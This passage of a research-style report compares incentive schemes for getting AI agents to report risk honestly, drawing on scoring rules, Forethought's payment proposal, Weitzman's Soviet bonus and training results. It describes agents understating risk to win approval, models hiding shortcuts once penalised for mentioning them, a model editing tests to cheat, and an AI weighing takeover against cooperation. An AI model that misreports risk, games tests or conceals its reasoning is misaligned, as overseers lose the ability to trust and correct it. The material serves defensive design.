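If the agent has to make the estimate, the company can try to make a refused plan as rewarding as an approved one, for example by giving a fixed reward for every estimate and a bonus once the outcome is known. But refused plans have no outcome, so only approved plans can earn the bonus. If the bonus is one minus the squared error, the agent then gains by falsely reporting a risk of 20%.

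The company can fix this by paying a set bonus for refused plans, equal to what an honest agent exactly at the limit *t* would expect from approval:

1 − *t*(1 − *t*)

At a limit of 20%, this is 0.84. An agent with a true risk of 10% expects 0.91 from an honest report and approval, so it goes ahead. An agent with a true risk of 30% would expect only 0.78 from claiming 20%, so it does better to report honestly and take the 0.84. Deliberately losing the data is also worse than taking the 0.84, because approved plans must have a reported risk of 20% or less, and a failure then earns at most 0.36.

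The agent may still gain something else from approval, such as the 0.04 for finishing the job. The company can add that amount to the payment for refused plans, which has the same effect as charging for approval. A mistake in the amount matters less now than when the company scored every report. If the company ignored the 0.04, the agent would understate only risks between 20% and about 27%, compared with 20% to 40% before. The range is narrower because the agent's loss from crossing the limit now rises in proportion to the excess risk, not with its square.

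One drawback of this scheme is that the agent has no reason to distinguish a 25% risk from a 90% one, since both earn 0.84. Another is that the agent could submit worthless plans and collect the reward for refusal with hardly any work, so the company would have to control how many plans it may submit.

All of this concerns reward during training, but an agent that wants something beyond its reward, such as continued access to the database, may not care about the bonus. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes paying such systems in resources they can spend on their own goals, subject to some vetting, and training them to prefer a modest, dependable payment to a gamble. In its main example, an AI sees a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it tries and a 51% chance that people will pay what they promised if it cooperates. With the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is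 its wealth in dollars, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Spread over time, that comes to about 10 cents a day. One use Forethought suggests is paying AIs to reveal that their goals differ from their developers'.

The argument works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed. This is harder to arrange for a risk estimate, because falsely reporting a 5% risk is much more likely to succeed than attempting a takeover, although the AI would also gain less from it. Liu and Saona showed that risk aversion can also distort the estimate. With this utility function and the Brier rule, a bonus of up to $100 would shift an estimate of 20% by about 8 percentage points, while a bonus of up to $1 would shift it by about 0.1 points. The proposal is still only an argument, and Forethought recommends that companies start by measuring how risk-averse their current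 AIs are.

### Weitzman's bonus

Soviet planners faced the opposite bias. Factory managers understated what they could produce, because a low target is easier to meet. A reform that began in 1971 made a factory's bonus depend on both the target it chose and its actual output. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyzes the incentives this created.

The planners propose a target *T*₀ and a basic bonus *b*. The manager then chooses a target *T*, and the factory produces *y*. The bonus is

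*b* + β(*T* − *T*₀) + α(*y* − *T*) if *y* is at least *T*

*b* + β(*T* − *T*₀) − γ(*T* − *y*) if *y* is below *T*

with 0 < α < β < γ. A manager who knows the output in advance does best to promise exactly that. Promising less gives up β − α for each unit, and promising more loses γ − β.

When output is uncertain, raising the target by one unit adds β to the bonus. It also costs α if output turns out to reach the target, and γ if it doesn't. The manager should therefore raise the target until

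P(*y* ≥ *T*) = (γ − β)/(γ − α)

Soviet guidelines set α at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it. If the two margins are equal, the right-hand side is one half, so the best promise is the median output.

The migration agent could promise how many of its next 100 migrations will keep every record. Suppose each migration independently has an 80% chance of doing so. With α = 0.7, β = 1 and γ = 1.3, the agent's best promise is 80. Raising γ to 3.7 lowers it to 75, which the agent has about a 90% chance of reaching. The company can thus choose how cautious the forecast should be. Weitzman recommends setting the three coefficients in proportion to the real value of a promised unit, the real value of an unexpected one, and the real loss from a missing one.

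If promising more also makes approval more likely, the agent behaves as though β were larger. An extra gain of 0.15 for each promised success raises the agent's best promise from 80 to 83, which it will reach only about a quarter of the time. If the extra gain is above 0.3, the agent does best to promise all 100.

The scheme fails in the other direction, toward low promises, when this year's forecast sets next year's target. Suppose each extra unit promised this year raises next year's *T*₀ by a fraction λ. Next year's bonus then falls by λβ, so the promise is worth only (1 − λ)β. If λ is 0.15, the agent's best promise falls from 80 to 77. Once λ reaches 0.3, its best choice is to promise as little as it can. Targets based on results are no safer. If next year's target rises one for one with this year's output, each successful migration beyond the promised number adds 0.7 to the bonus now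 and takes away 1 later, so the agent gains by doing fewer migrations.

Weitzman left such effects out of the formal model. The reform reduced them by setting the figures for five years at a time, but a manager could still expect good results to bring harder targets later. Ordinary training scores each job separately, so the problem would affect an AI agent only if its reward covered several jobs or it had goals that extended beyond a single job.

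### Penalties for admitting risk

A developer who wants safer plans might penalize the agent for writing that a plan is risky. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar training run at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

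*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% fall was in the frequency of words associated with hacking, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. If that means 26% more shortcuts, silent ones roughly quadrupled and acknowledged ones fell by only about a tenth. Mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant in a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

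If a migration agent is penalized for writing "the backup is untested", it can avoid the penalty by testing the backup or by leaving out the sentence, and leaving it out is less work. An approval rule that rejects every plan with a high stated risk gives the agent the same choice, although the rule acts on the report rather than the reasoning. Google's stated policy, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

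Keeping a model's written reasoning hidden from the reward function takes careful engineering as well as a policy. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward function during the training of several Claude models. Anthropic traced its accidents to several misconfigurations and froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. A company that promised not to penalize its agent for confessing could break that promise through a similar error without noticing.

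Google's result concerns shortcuts in one small run, so applying it to forecasts is an inference. Penalties can also work when a model can't avoid them by changing its wording. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve programming problems in an environment where it could edit the tests. A monitor read the model's activations as it wrote, and training penalized signs of cheating. The share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model still produced honest, correct solutions, and the monitor stayed accurate as the model changed.

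That monitor was trained on examples of cheating that were visible in the finished code and tests. A monitor for understated risk would need examples in which the agent can be shown to have reported a lower estimate than it had, and those are much harder to collect. Jiang and colleagues also found that a monitor trained only on successful cheating was poor at recognizing failed attempts. A monitor for risk reports should therefore be trained on every understated risk, including those where no data was lost.

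### The designs compared

The table includes the designs from earlier sections. "Gain from approval" means whatever the agent earns because a plan goes ahead.

| Design | Incentive it removes | Incentive it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration reward | Exaggerating at no cost | Understating risk near an approval limit | Training experiments, mostly on small models |
| Charge for approval | Gain from approval, if the charge is right | Misreporting when the charge is wrong | Proof |
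| Stricter approval limit | Exaggerating to get unacceptable plans approved | Exaggerating on acceptable plans | Proof |
| Random runs of refused plans | Seeking or avoiding refusal to escape scoring | Nearly all the gain from approval | Proof |
| Several analyzers, with the worst rating deciding | Underrating dangers that another analyzer recognizes | Underrating dangers that only the agent can see | OpenHands offers it |
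| Zero-sum predictors | Steering decisions toward predictable outcomes | Collusion, and changing the outcome directly | Proof and a small simulation |
| Confession | Hiding past misconduct to protect the answer's reward | The misconduct itself, padding with caveats, and hiding risk if the confession decides approval | OpenAI's tests on GPT-5 Thinking |
| Separate estimator | The estimator's gain from approval | The agent's gain from a misleading record | Question-answering experiments, with shared errors on programming tasks |
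| Bonus for refused plans as well | Most of the gain from approval | Submitting worthless plans | The derivation above |
| Payment in resources | Deceiving for goals beyond the reward, if the AI trusts the offer | Deceiving when success looks likelier than payment | Forethought's argument |
| Weitzman's bonus | Promising too little to get an easy target | Promising too little to keep later targets low, or too much to win approval | Proof by Weitzman, and Soviet use from 1971 |
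| Penalty for admitting risk | Openly proposing risky plans | Hiding the risk | One small accidental run at Google, on shortcuts |
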